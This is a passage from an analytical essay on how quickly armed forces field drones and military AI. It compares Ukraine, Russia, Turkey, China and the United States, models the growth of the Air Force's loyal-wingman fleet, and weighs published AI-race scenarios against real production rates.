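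Zelensky's figure is a political claim, but two others roughly support it. Steckler reports that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day in late 2025, or 3.3 million a year. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the ministry's purchasing agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same part of 2025. Multiplying 3.3 million by 3.7 gives about 12 million a year. The match is loose because the agency is not the only buyer. The headline also overstates the ministry's announcement, which described a 270 percent rise in deliveries rather than a 370 percent rise in production.

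Most of these drones are small and fly only as far as the front line. Ukraine also builds about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Ukraine was not always quick. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* describes a prewar process at least as slow as the Pentagon's:

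| Stage | Before 2022 | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1 to 2 years | As little as 2 weeks for drones |

*Sources: CSIS and, for the two weeks, Steckler.*

Contracts and production then took another two and a half to six years, so a new weapon took seven to 28 years in all. Between 2014 and 2020 the military got only 13 percent of the new or upgraded equipment it asked for. About a fifth of the research projects active in 2020 had been running for 20 years or more with few results, and officials told CSIS that these projects often existed only to enable corruption.

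Ukraine had few modern aircraft in those years and was fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas from 2014, yet private companies there were building drones only in tiny numbers. A lack of expensive jets was therefore not enough to make Ukraine an early adopter. It did have another kind of legacy investment in Ukroboronprom, a state-owned conglomerate that made nearly all the country's conventional weapons and concentrated on keeping Soviet-era designs in production.

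After the invasion, the government turned to private firms and let units buy equipment directly. A new system now needs only permission for operational use instead of going through the full adoption process, so soldiers can try it in combat before the ministry commits to it. Between January and late September 2026, the ministry approved 650 types of drone, most of them Ukrainian (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems*, 2026). They included 238 attack copters, 231 drones with fiber-optic links and 42 interceptors for shooting down other drones. In November, the government shortened approvals again, allowing electronic-warfare equipment into use within ten days of passing its tests (UNN, *В Украине упростили кодификацию новых оборонных разработок*, 2026).

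Ukraine can approve drones this fast because they are cheap enough to abandon. When equipment fails at the front, a soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it." An air force could not do the same with a $30 million loyal wingman.

Senior Ukrainian officers still resisted drones. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defense analyst, told Steckler that top leaders first opposed first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video, and later opposed fiber-optic ones, because both seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from frontline units overrode these doubts. The Ukrainian officers had no large fleet of modern jets to protect, so some of the US resistance that looks like loyalty to crewed platforms may instead be distrust of weapons that seem low-tech. In 2024 Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces, which gave drone officers their own command,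 something US Air Force drone pilots had long lacked.

### What AI guidance adds, and what pilots still do

Russian jamming usually breaks the radio link near the end of an attack, when the drone is flying low. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target from a distance, and software then keeps it in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. CSIS found that by early 2025 drones could typically lock on from about a kilometer away in combat, up from 300 meters.

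According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit could then expect to use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study counts a drone as successful if it comes within a reasonable radius of the target, so the share that destroy anything is lower. Kirichenko (2025) gives a higher starting point, with accuracy rising from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent.

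How much money a guidance module saves depends a good deal on the drone's success rate without it. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module for $300. If the drone itself costs $500, each success costs about $3,300 without the module at a 15 percent success rate, and about $1,070 with it at 75 percent. Under Kirichenko's figures, the cost falls only from $1,250 to $1,000, though the module would still save pilots' time, which Ukraine is short of.

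AI guidance also started from a very small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's production. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Steckler reports that many FPV drones now have some AI guidance but doesn't give a share.

Every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one operator, and some need a whole crew. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines remotely. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, whereas CSIS found that a soldier can learn to use the autonomous features in a day or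 less. The shorter training gives Ukraine a strong reason to want autonomy, so its continued recruitment of pilots suggests that the software is not yet good enough.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concludes that no one has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that a country can adopt uncrewed weapons quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it can adopt autonomous ones.

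### Sea drones against the Black Sea Fleet

Ukraine lost most of its navy when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and scuttled its flagship soon after the 2022 invasion began. It then built small, fast boats packed with explosives, which operators steer by satellite link. In early 2024 these boats sank three Russian warships in under five weeks: the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov.

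Ukraine has since put missiles on some of the boats. In May 2025 its military intelligence agency said one of these boats had shot down two Su-30 fighters. That December its security service said an underwater drone had crippled a submarine in port at Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage.

Russia moved most of its larger ships out of Sevastopol, its main base in Crimea, and Ukraine reopened its ports to grain ships without Russia's agreement. Sea drones were only partly responsible. Missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the Moskva, in 2022 and wrecked a submarine in dry dock the next year. Turkey also closed its straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships in February 2022, so Russia could not replace its losses with ships from other fleets.

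This campaign fits the claim about legacy platforms better than anything else in Ukraine's record. A navy with frigates might have spent its money keeping them afloat. However, Ukraine's navy did not lead the effort. Military intelligence and the security service ran the best-known sea drones, as the CIA did with the forerunner of the Predator. An organization that has never owned warships has no fleet of its own to protect from a cheap way of sinking them, even if its country's navy does.

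Ukraine still intends to buy crewed aircraft despite its success with drones. In late 2025 it signed letters of intent for up to 150 Swedish Gripen fighters and up to 100 French Rafales. It mostly uses drones alongside artillery and infantry, and they have not replaced fighters.

### Turkey's empty flight deck

In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program for buying the S-400, a Russian air-defense system. Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35As. It was also building the TCG Anadolu, an amphibious assault ship with a short flight deck and a bow ramp, from which it hoped to fly the F-35B, a version that can land vertically.

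Turkey had no jets to put on the Anadolu, so it adapted the ship for drones. The ship entered service in April 2023, and in November 2024 a Bayraktar TB3, a propeller-driven armed drone with folding wings, took off from it and landed back aboard. The TB3 is simpler than the X-47B, and the ship's ramp let it take off without a catapult.

This episode is the closest the record comes to an experiment. An outside decision took away the crewed aircraft while the ship stayed the same, and drones replaced them. If Turkey had received its F-35Bs, the drones would have had to compete with them for deck space, as an armed drone would have with Super Hornets on an American carrier. Turkey also had no corps of carrier pilots to object.

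Turkey's drone industry predates its loss of the F-35. Turkish forces were using the armed TB2 drone against Kurdish militants by 2016, after the United States had declined to sell them armed drones. Turkey also kept investing in crewed fighters after losing the F-35. It still flies more than 200 F-16s. Its own stealth fighter, the KAAN, first flew in 2024, and it ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons in October 2025.

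Turkey's most ambitious drone is the Kizilelma, a jet Baykar built to fight other aircraft and attack ground targets. Baykar handed the first three to the Turkish military on November 19, 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026). The aircraft can carry about 3,300 pounds of weapons and equipment. A year before the delivery, a Kizilelma shot down a jet-powered target drone with a Turkish radar-guided missile. The US Air Force's CCAs had fired only at virtual targets by the time of the delivery.

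Baykar calls the Kizilelma the first uncrewed fighter in service anywhere, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. But Al-Monitor notes that China put a jet-powered combat drone, the GJ-11, into service in 2025, so Baykar's claim depends on counting the Kizilelma as a fighter and the GJ-11 as something else. The delivery of three aircraft also doesn't amount to a fielded force, and nobody outside the Turkish military can yet say what a unit can do with them.

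Turkey developed the Kızılelma at a good but not extraordinary pace. Baykar published the design in July 2021, flew the first aircraft in December 2022, and made the first delivery almost four years after that flight. The Kızılelma had flown about 600 test and training sorties by then, according to Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*. The American CCAs first flew in 2025, and the US Air Force expects a usable capability near the end of the decade, so the United States may take about as long despite having far more fighters.

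Turkey's time savings came before the Kizilelma's first flight. Baykar says it paid for the project entirely itself, so it did not have to wait for an approved requirement or a budget line. Its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is also Erdoğan's son-in-law. Bayraktar described the aircraft as a "20-year dream," which would put its origins long before the F-35 dispute. Access to money and to the president probably sped up the Kizilelma more than the absence of F-35s did.

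### China buys both

China's crewed forces are large and growing. Outside estimates put its fleet of J-20 stealth fighters at about 300. In November 2025 it commissioned the Fujian, its third aircraft carrier and the first with electromagnetic catapults, and the Pentagon expects China to have nine by 2035. A new crewed stealth aircraft appeared over Chengdu in December 2024.

At the same time, China has built combat drones and a ship to launch them. The Sichuan, the first Type 076 amphibious assault ship, displaces more than 40,000 tonnes at full load. Its catapult and arresting gear can launch and recover fixed-wing drones. On October 30, 2026, a navy source announced that the GJ-21, a stealth reconnaissance and attack drone, had taken off from the ship and landed on it, according to Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff,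 landing* (2026).

China publishes little about how its weapons perform, so it is important to separate what outsiders can confirm from what the government has only announced or displayed.

| System | What outsiders can confirm | What rests on official word |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan, drone-launching ship | China launched it in December 2024 and began sea trials in November 2025 | Its equipment works as intended, and it will join the navy "soon" (announced December 6, 2026) |
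| GJ-21, ship-based stealth drone | It flies, and an unofficial photograph shows it with a landing hook lowered | It has taken off from the Sichuan and landed on it |
| GJ-11, land-based stealth drone | It flies, and official video from 2025 shows it beside a J-20 | How many are in service and what they can do |
| Uncrewed aircraft in the Beijing parade of September 2025 | Airframes or models exist | Whether they work with fighters, or work at all |

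*Sources: China Military's *China's amphibious assault ship "Sichuan" to be commissioned into PLA Navy* (2026), Xinhua, Satam (2026), in *China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD*, Al-Monitor and Global Times' *China’s first carrier-borne armed reconnaissance stealth drone GJ-21 completes takeoff, landing* (2026).*

Satam points out that neither the military nor state media released a picture or video of the GJ-21's flight from the ship. A week later, state media were still illustrating the story with a simulated animation (Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone’s takeoff* (2026)). The flight probably happened, since the ship and the drone both exist and China would risk embarrassment by inventing it. But the judgment Xinhua quotes from its source, that the navy has "acquired the capability" to operate such drones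 from large ships, goes too far, since the X-47B's carrier landings in 2013 did not give the US Navy that capability.

If the announcement is accurate, China's first such landing came 13 years after the American one. Its land-based program was not fast either. The prototype that became the GJ-11 first flew in November 2013, and the drone entered service about 12 years later, close to the average for a major American program. But China kept going and put a stealthy attack drone into service, while the United States chose a tanker.

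China's record is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Its leaders have invested heavily in crewed jets and carriers without giving up stealthy combat drones. One reason may be that the official defense budget has grown by about 7 percent a year, so the services have less need to cut one program to pay for another. CCA benefited from new money in much the same way.

China's crewed fleet is also younger. Its first carrier entered service in 2012, so its navy does not have generations of admirals who built their careers flying from carriers. The fleet is growing fast, which leaves room for new kinds of aircraft. A large crewed force may slow the adoption of drones mainly when it is old and the budget is flat.

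China has also avoided the sharpest competition for deck space, which is between drones and crewed jets. China Military lists drones, helicopters and amphibious equipment as the Sichuan's load, but no crewed jets. An expert quoted by Global Times thinks the GJ-21 could later fly from aircraft carriers, where it would have to share the deck with crewed fighters. If China puts many attack drones on the carrier Fujian, that will be much stronger evidence than the Sichuan against the claim that investment in crewed platforms slows adoption.

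### War, wages and distance

Apart from legacy investment, war is the most important factor that could explain the differences. Ukraine's stock of modern aircraft barely changed in 2022, but its approval times fell from years to weeks. Russia began the war with a large air force, a large navy and thousands of tanks, yet it too now builds millions of drones a year, and it adopted fiber-optic drones before Ukraine did. If investment in crewed platforms strongly slowed adoption in all conditions, Russia should have fallen well behind Ukraine.

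The type of war also affects how quickly a military adopts autonomous systems. The fighting in Donbas before 2022 did not speed up Ukraine's procurement, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not lead the United States to build millions of drones. Ukraine's survival now depends on reducing its need for soldiers, because Russia has far more of them. CSIS found that military and industry officials repeatedly named replacing people in direct combat as their central goal.

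Costs also favor these countries. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a drone manufacturer, told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. Ukrainian and Russian factories use cheap Chinese parts that American rules largely keep out of US weapons. China has restricted exports of key components to Ukraine, which still partly depends on them. China supplies more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, so its military can draw on a larger drone industry than any other country's. The US military would face these cost differences even if it had no fighters.

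Low wages and cheap motors help a country build FPV drones by the million, but they matter less for a stealthy jet drone, where the engine, radar and software are the hard parts. Turkey's Kizilelma and China's GJ-11 therefore need another explanation, such as private money for the Kizilelma and a growing military budget for the GJ-11.

The distance to the enemy also differs. Ukraine's drone pilots work a few miles from the front line, and Sevastopol is about 190 miles from Odesa. The US military is preparing for a war over Taiwan, which is about 1,700 miles from its bases on Guam. An FPV drone cannot fly that far, and a drone that could would cost far more. Geography explains part of the American preference for large, expensive aircraft. The US military fielded the LUCAS attack drone quickly partly because Central Command's enemy was much closer.

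### How far the comparison goes

| Force | Crewed platforms | In a full-scale war? | Adoption of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2014 to 2021 | Few modern ones | No | Slow |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Few modern ones | Yes | Very fast |
| Russia since 2022 | Many | Yes | Very fast |
| Turkey | Many, but no F-35s | No | Armed drones by 2016, first combat jets in 2026 |
| Australia | Few | No | Ordered its first operational loyal wingmen in 2025 |
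| China | Many, and growing | No | Combat jets in service in 2025, in unknown numbers |
| United States | The most | No | Loyal wingmen expected near 2030 |

Ukraine adopted autonomous systems faster after 2022, and Russia has moved at a similar speed. Both facts suggest that a war for survival affects the pace of adoption more than the size of the crewed fleet does. The comparison with Russia is weaker evidence, because the two countries also share cheap labor and Chinese parts, which could explain their similar speed.

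Among countries not fighting such a war, those with fewer crewed aircraft have not clearly adopted autonomous systems faster. These countries are at most a few years apart, and first flights, orders and deliveries are different milestones.

This does not show that legacy investment has no effect. It could easily delay a program by three or four years without showing up in a comparison of so few countries, each with its own budget, enemies and industry. The best evidence for an effect is a single ship, the Anadolu. Choosing countries known for their drones also biases the comparison, because it leaves out countries with few crewed aircraft and few drones. New Zealand, for example, disbanded its only fighter force in 2001, but it had no pressing enemy and did not replace the fighters with combat drones over the next two decades.

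Ukraine may eventually provide a better test. Its fast approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials told CSIS they expect every system to go through the full adoption process again once the fighting ends. By then Ukraine may also be receiving Gripens and Rafales and paying for their squadrons, bases and maintenance contracts. If drone purchases then fall sharply while the threat from Russia remains, researchers will be able to see how much of the slowdown comes from the old procedures and how much from the new jets.

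## What slow fielding means for forecasts of a military AI race

Most forecasts of a military AI race focus on when AI will be good enough to do a job such as flying a fighter or picking targets. Forecasting military power also requires estimating how long an armed force will take to field the AI once it works. Ukraine cut part of that delay from years to weeks, but only after Russia invaded. Political scientists have studied earlier weapons to judge how long the delay might be for countries at peace.

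### Money and organizational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, set out his adoption-capacity theory in a 2010 book. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book, a state that wants a military innovation needs two things. It needs the money to buy or build the technology, and an organization able to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. Horowitz's cases show how the two requirements combine:

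| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Most naval powers dropped out, or countered carriers with submarines and missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | To few states, which widened the gap between the major powers and the rest |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

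*Source: Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book.*

By this reasoning, loyal wingmen are expensive but fairly easy for an air force to absorb, because they join existing squadrons. Steckler similarly thinks the Air Force's CCA program largely extends what the service already does, while cheap quadcopters in large numbers require new logistics, training and tactics. A rich force with many fighters should therefore adopt loyal wingmen more readily than quadcopters, and a poor one should do the reverse. The American and Ukrainian records fit that pattern, although Ukraine's war would also explain its choice.

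Horowitz also discusses HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906. It was so much better than earlier battleships that they all lost much of their value, including Britain's own. Germany then closed part of the gap because it did not have a large out-of-date fleet to rebuild or abandon. Britain's lead shrank even though its old ships had not slowed it down, since it built the new type first. The American lead in crewed aircraft could shrink the same way if drones make fighters less useful, even if the United States fields drones as early as anyone.

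The organizational half of the theory is hard to measure. For terrorist groups, Horowitz used age as a sign of rigidity, and critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size was a better one. The US Air Force is old and large, so it looks rigid by either measure. But a forecaster can't use either measure to estimate how many years to add to a program's timeline.

### Why spread may matter more than invention

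Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains more from spreading a technology widely than from inventing it. The Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) quotes him as writing that without diffusion, "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter." In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he applies the argument to the rivalry between the US and China.

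In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) examine AI's implications for armed forces by treating it as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies. Their model is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy at first. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Military electrification also took many decades, because each branch had to find its own uses for it, from searchlights to submarine engines.

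Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favor militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it could not exploit its early start. If AI follows this pattern, a country could lead in military AI for a year or two and gain little from it.

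The argument rests mainly on electricity, which is an imperfect comparison for AI. An army had to string wires and install generators before it could use electricity, whereas a modern force can send new software over networks it already has. The argument also doesn't clearly favor the United States or China, because AI-enabled weapons draw on both the civilian AI and drone industries. American companies build the leading AI models, but Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the commercial drone market even in the United States, according to Steckler.

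### What a major war would remove

Steckler's analysis of eight barriers to military AI allows a more detailed forecast, because he considers how a total war with a rival such as China would affect each one.

| Barrier | In a total war |
|---|---|
| Political obstacles | Among the first to fall, as budgets pass quickly |
| Bureaucratic processes | Speed up soon after politics does |
| Cultural inertia | Persists early on, then gives way once the consequences are plain |
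| Testing requirements | Shrink, but commanders still refuse equipment that endangers their own troops |
| Technical problems | Benefit from more money and talent, though the hardest may not yield |
| Industrial challenges | Ease as factories expand, but shortages of key components and high labor costs remain |
| Integration | Remains highly complex, because units need new doctrine, training and supply chains |
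| Oversight | Some procedures speed up, but commanders still approve the use of force |

*Source: Steckler.*

Politics, bureaucracy and culture are the barriers most closely tied to crewed fleets, and Steckler expects all three to weaken in a war. Legacy investment should therefore matter most when forecasting what each side will own on the first day of fighting. After that, the number of factories and trained people would matter more.

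His historical examples suggest that even urgent wartime changes take a long time. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and it still rushed the B-29 bomber into production so early that engine trouble destroyed more of them than enemy fire did. The United States agreed to send F-16s to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukrainian pilots could fly them consistently. It took this long even though the F-16 was a 45-year-old design with a worldwide supply of parts, and the pilots who trained on it were among Ukraine's best.

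Peacetime delays can be much longer. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. Steckler argues that changing how soldiers fight is harder than changing how they exercise, and no one lobbies Congress to keep a particular exercise.

### Fast software and slow aircraft

AI that runs on existing networks has spread much faster than the fitness test did. With Maven, the targeting software, users have gone from under 100 targets a day to as many as 5,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. American forces were operating at more than twice the pace they had at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

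Steckler doubts that this speed brought strategic success. He notes that the bombing of Iran struggled to produce favorable results, and compares it to Vietnam, where sortie and bomb counts were a famously poor measure of progress.

American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could process that many in less than three days. The pace of strikes also depended on aircraft, missiles, crews and the number of targets worth hitting, none of which faster software increases. Speeding up one step of an operation fiftyfold can therefore speed up the whole operation by much less.

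Speed is also hard to interpret without accuracy data. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has changed since then, and the Pentagon has no independent means of measuring whether it now matches human accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry want more government testing of AI, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. But the missing data is a problem for forecasters whatever their politics.

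Even software spreads unevenly in the Pentagon. A security authorization for one system can take 12 to 18 months, while the leading AI models change every few months. In a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers, none reported an authorization in under six months. These delays come from rules that officials wrote for systems that rarely change and from a shortage of engineers with security clearances, and they have little to do with crewed platforms.

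### Autonomy installed in existing aircraft

A force can also install autonomy in aircraft it already owns, an option between adding software to a network and fielding a new drone. The best-known example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test flight software and that AI flew in practice dogfights in September 2023. According to DARPA, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in the ten months before those dogfights. In 2024 the Air Force began sending more F-16s to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida for similar modifications, under a project called VENOM.

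In these projects, the legacy platform speeds up the arrival of AI. The jet, its spare parts, its mechanics and its airfield are already in place, so engineers can concentrate on the software. A pilot in the cockpit can take over when something goes wrong, which makes testing safer. People with a stake in the F-16 also have reason to welcome a project that makes it more useful.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* projects that the Air Force will still have 605 F-16s in 2040, with an average age of 48. If the Air Force could fit all of them with a reliable autonomy kit, it would gain more uncrewed fighters than the number of CCAs it plans to have in 2032. But VENOM is meant to develop software for other aircraft, and jets that old may be poor candidates for a refit. On average, F-16s of this type were available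 to fly only 54 percent of the time in their 35th year, and their availability has been falling as they age.

Adding autonomy software to an old jet may also bring only small gains, as replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did in factories that kept their old layout. An F-16 without a pilot still has a cockpit and needs a runway, and its designers limited its turns to what a human body can withstand. Most of the gains from autonomy may not come until engineers design aircraft around it.

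Crews can also delay new software on existing platforms. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard about the episode from a Navy officer, blames the lack of doctrine and training. But a captain facing missile attacks also has good reason not to change the ship's software during the fighting.

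### How quickly the mix of aircraft can change

For AI that needs new aircraft, production sets the pace, and a simple formula gives a rough forecast. Suppose an air force keeps F crewed fighters and receives d drones a year. After t years it has d × t drones, so the uncrewed share of the fleet is

share = (d × t) ÷ (F + d × t)

The drones catch up with the crewed fighters when d × t equals F, which takes F ÷ d years.

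The US Air Force plans to have at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in service by 2032. That is about 83 a year if they arrive evenly from the end of 2026 to the end of 2032. The service has about 1,300 crewed fighters today, counting spare aircraft, so F is about 1,300.

| Deliveries | CCAs a year | CCAs at the end of 2032 | Uncrewed share | Years until half the fleet is uncrewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
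| Half the planned rate | 42 | 250 | 16% | 31 |
| Air Force plan | 83 | 500 | 28% | 16 |
| Twice the planned rate | 167 | 1,000 | 43% | 8 |

On the current plan, most of the Air Force's combat jets would still have pilots in the early 2040s. Even at twice the planned rate, that would not change before the mid-2030s.

The choice of F also matters. *USAF Needs ‘1,509 Combat-Ready Jets’ by 2035* (Gray, 2026) describes the Air Force's goal of 1,509 crewed fighters by 2035. With that many, 500 drones would be 25 percent of the combined fleet. The Congressional Budget Office counts fighters more broadly, including those used for training, and projects that the Air Force will have 2,400 in 2040. If the service reaches its eventual goal of about 1,000 CCAs by then, drones will make up 29 percent of the total.

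Existing fleets therefore slow the change in two ways. A large F makes any number of new drones a smaller share of the fleet, and running those fighters leaves less money to raise d. Retiring fighters would raise the uncrewed share at once, but it would leave a weaker force until the drones arrived.

Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* reports a goal of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032, which matches the last row of the table. But half of them are Massed Modular Aircraft that will replace the Reaper drone, so they will barely affect the balance between fighters and CCAs.

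The formula probably overstates the drone share in the first few years, because deliveries usually start slowly and build up. It also ignores losses, which would be heavy in a war because the Air Force wants drones it is willing to lose. Finally, it counts every aircraft equally. A CCA with two missiles is less capable than an F-35, so drones will make up a smaller share of combat power than of aircraft.

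Even the planned rate may be optimistic. According to the Congressional Budget Office, fighters generally enter service two or three years after the military buys them. If CCAs take two years, the Air Force must order all 500 by 2030. Its 2027 request would pay for around 40, so it would need to buy about 150 a year from 2028 to 2030. CCAs are simpler than fighters and might take less time. DefenseScoop reported in September 2026 that the first ones were already coming off production lines.

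### Promised and actual dates

Official plans like this one have a mixed record. The table compares the dates officials announced for four uncrewed programs and one software effort with what happened.

| Program | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, carrier drone for surveillance and strike | 24 aircraft in service by 2020 | Two years late by 2015; the Navy dropped it in 2016 |
| MQ-25, carrier tanker drone | First usable capability in 2025 | Now expected in 2029 |
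| Replicator, several kinds of cheap drone | Multiple thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline |
| CCA, loyal wingman | Production order by October 2026 | Ordered in June 2026 |
| Pentagon's priority AI projects | First demonstrations by July 2026 | Deadline missed, with no public statement on progress by mid-August |

*Sources: GAO, Congressional Research Service, Steckler, U.S. Air Force, Kane and Chaudhry.*

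CCA is the exception so far. But the June contracts (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*) only cleared the aircraft to enter production, and an order is an earlier and easier milestone than a working squadron. The MQ-25 seemed on track at a similar point in 2018, when the Navy picked Boeing and planned to have the tanker in the fleet in seven years. The Navy now expects it to take 11. If CCA deliveries stretched by the same proportion, the Air Force would have about 320 drones at the end of 2032, or 20 percent of the fleet.

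Five programs are a small sample, and some are well known partly because they fell behind schedule. The LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in less than a year, but it was a cheap copy of a proven design, which a stealthy combat drone is unlikely to be.

### Forecasts of AI capability missed in the other direction

Forecasters of AI itself have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated the pace of progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard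 mathematics problems. Models reached 94 percent by September.

A forecaster who accepts the military's schedules and typical predictions about AI would therefore expect drones too soon and capable software too late, and would underestimate the gap between what AI can do and what armed forces have fielded. In that case, the weapons a force has in 2032 may carry far better software than their designers expected, on airframes that arrived late and in smaller numbers than planned.

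Todd's results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on Ding. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two passed $100 billion in July. Revenue measures how many people and firms pay for AI, so software also spread through the civilian economy faster than forecasters expected. Electricity's slow diffusion may be a better guide to AI that needs machines than to AI that needs only a subscription.

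### The delay that race scenarios assume

Published scenarios of an AI race differ in how they treat fielding. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be militarily decisive. He compared it to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

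The comparison is useful because the coalition won with weapons it had already fielded. The F-117 stealth fighter, for example, had first flown ten years earlier. If an air force waits two or three years for a fighter ordered from a running production line, most of a lead of one to three years would be gone before the first new aircraft arrived, even without counting design time. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore depends on AI that makes production much faster or wins without new vehicles. He suggests that early superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, and he expects AI to direct human factory workers until robots can take over.

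*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, deals with production more explicitly. In it, AI designs robots at superhuman speed, and physical construction is the bottleneck. An AI company buys and converts car factories, and robot production is on course for a million a month in 2028, within about a year of the first superhuman AI researchers.

Ukraine offers a rough check on that number. By President Zelensky's figure of 10 million a year, it now makes more than 800,000 drones a month, a rate it took over four years of war to reach. Most of those drones are small quadcopters with cheap motors, far simpler than a humanoid robot or an autonomous vehicle. But Ukraine had much less money than the scenario's company and had to build its factories under bombardment. The scenario's pace is still several times faster than any on record in military production, so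 it depends almost entirely on how much superhuman AI would speed up a factory.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a state that sees a rival approaching dominance in AI to sabotage the rival's projects, starting with cyberattacks, before the rival can use its advantage. A long fielding delay would give such a state more time to act. Slow fielding could delay AI's decisive effect on a war without delaying the crisis, because governments may react to what they expect a rival to field.

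### Whether AI could shorten the delay

The strongest objection to forecasts based on past programs is that AI may speed up future ones. Very capable AI could design an aircraft, write its software, simulate its tests and plan its production line. Past programs didn't have such help, so their average timelines may be a poor guide to the 2030s.

How much time AI saves depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a drone program takes 12 years, with three to approve and fund it, five to design it and write its software, and four to test and produce it. If AI makes the design stage ten times faster, the program still takes seven and a half years. If leaders also cut approval and funding to one year, it takes five and a half. If AI then halves the time for testing and production, it takes three and a half. Making the design stage instantaneous would save only another six months.

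In this example, faster design saves four and a half years, more than any earlier reform has saved. But approval depends on officials and Congress, who can ignore an AI's advice just as they can ignore anyone else's. Existing programs keep their hold on the budget at that stage, so legacy platforms account for a larger share of the remaining delay. Approval takes a quarter of the original 12-year program, but 40 percent of the seven and a half years that remain once AI has sped up design.

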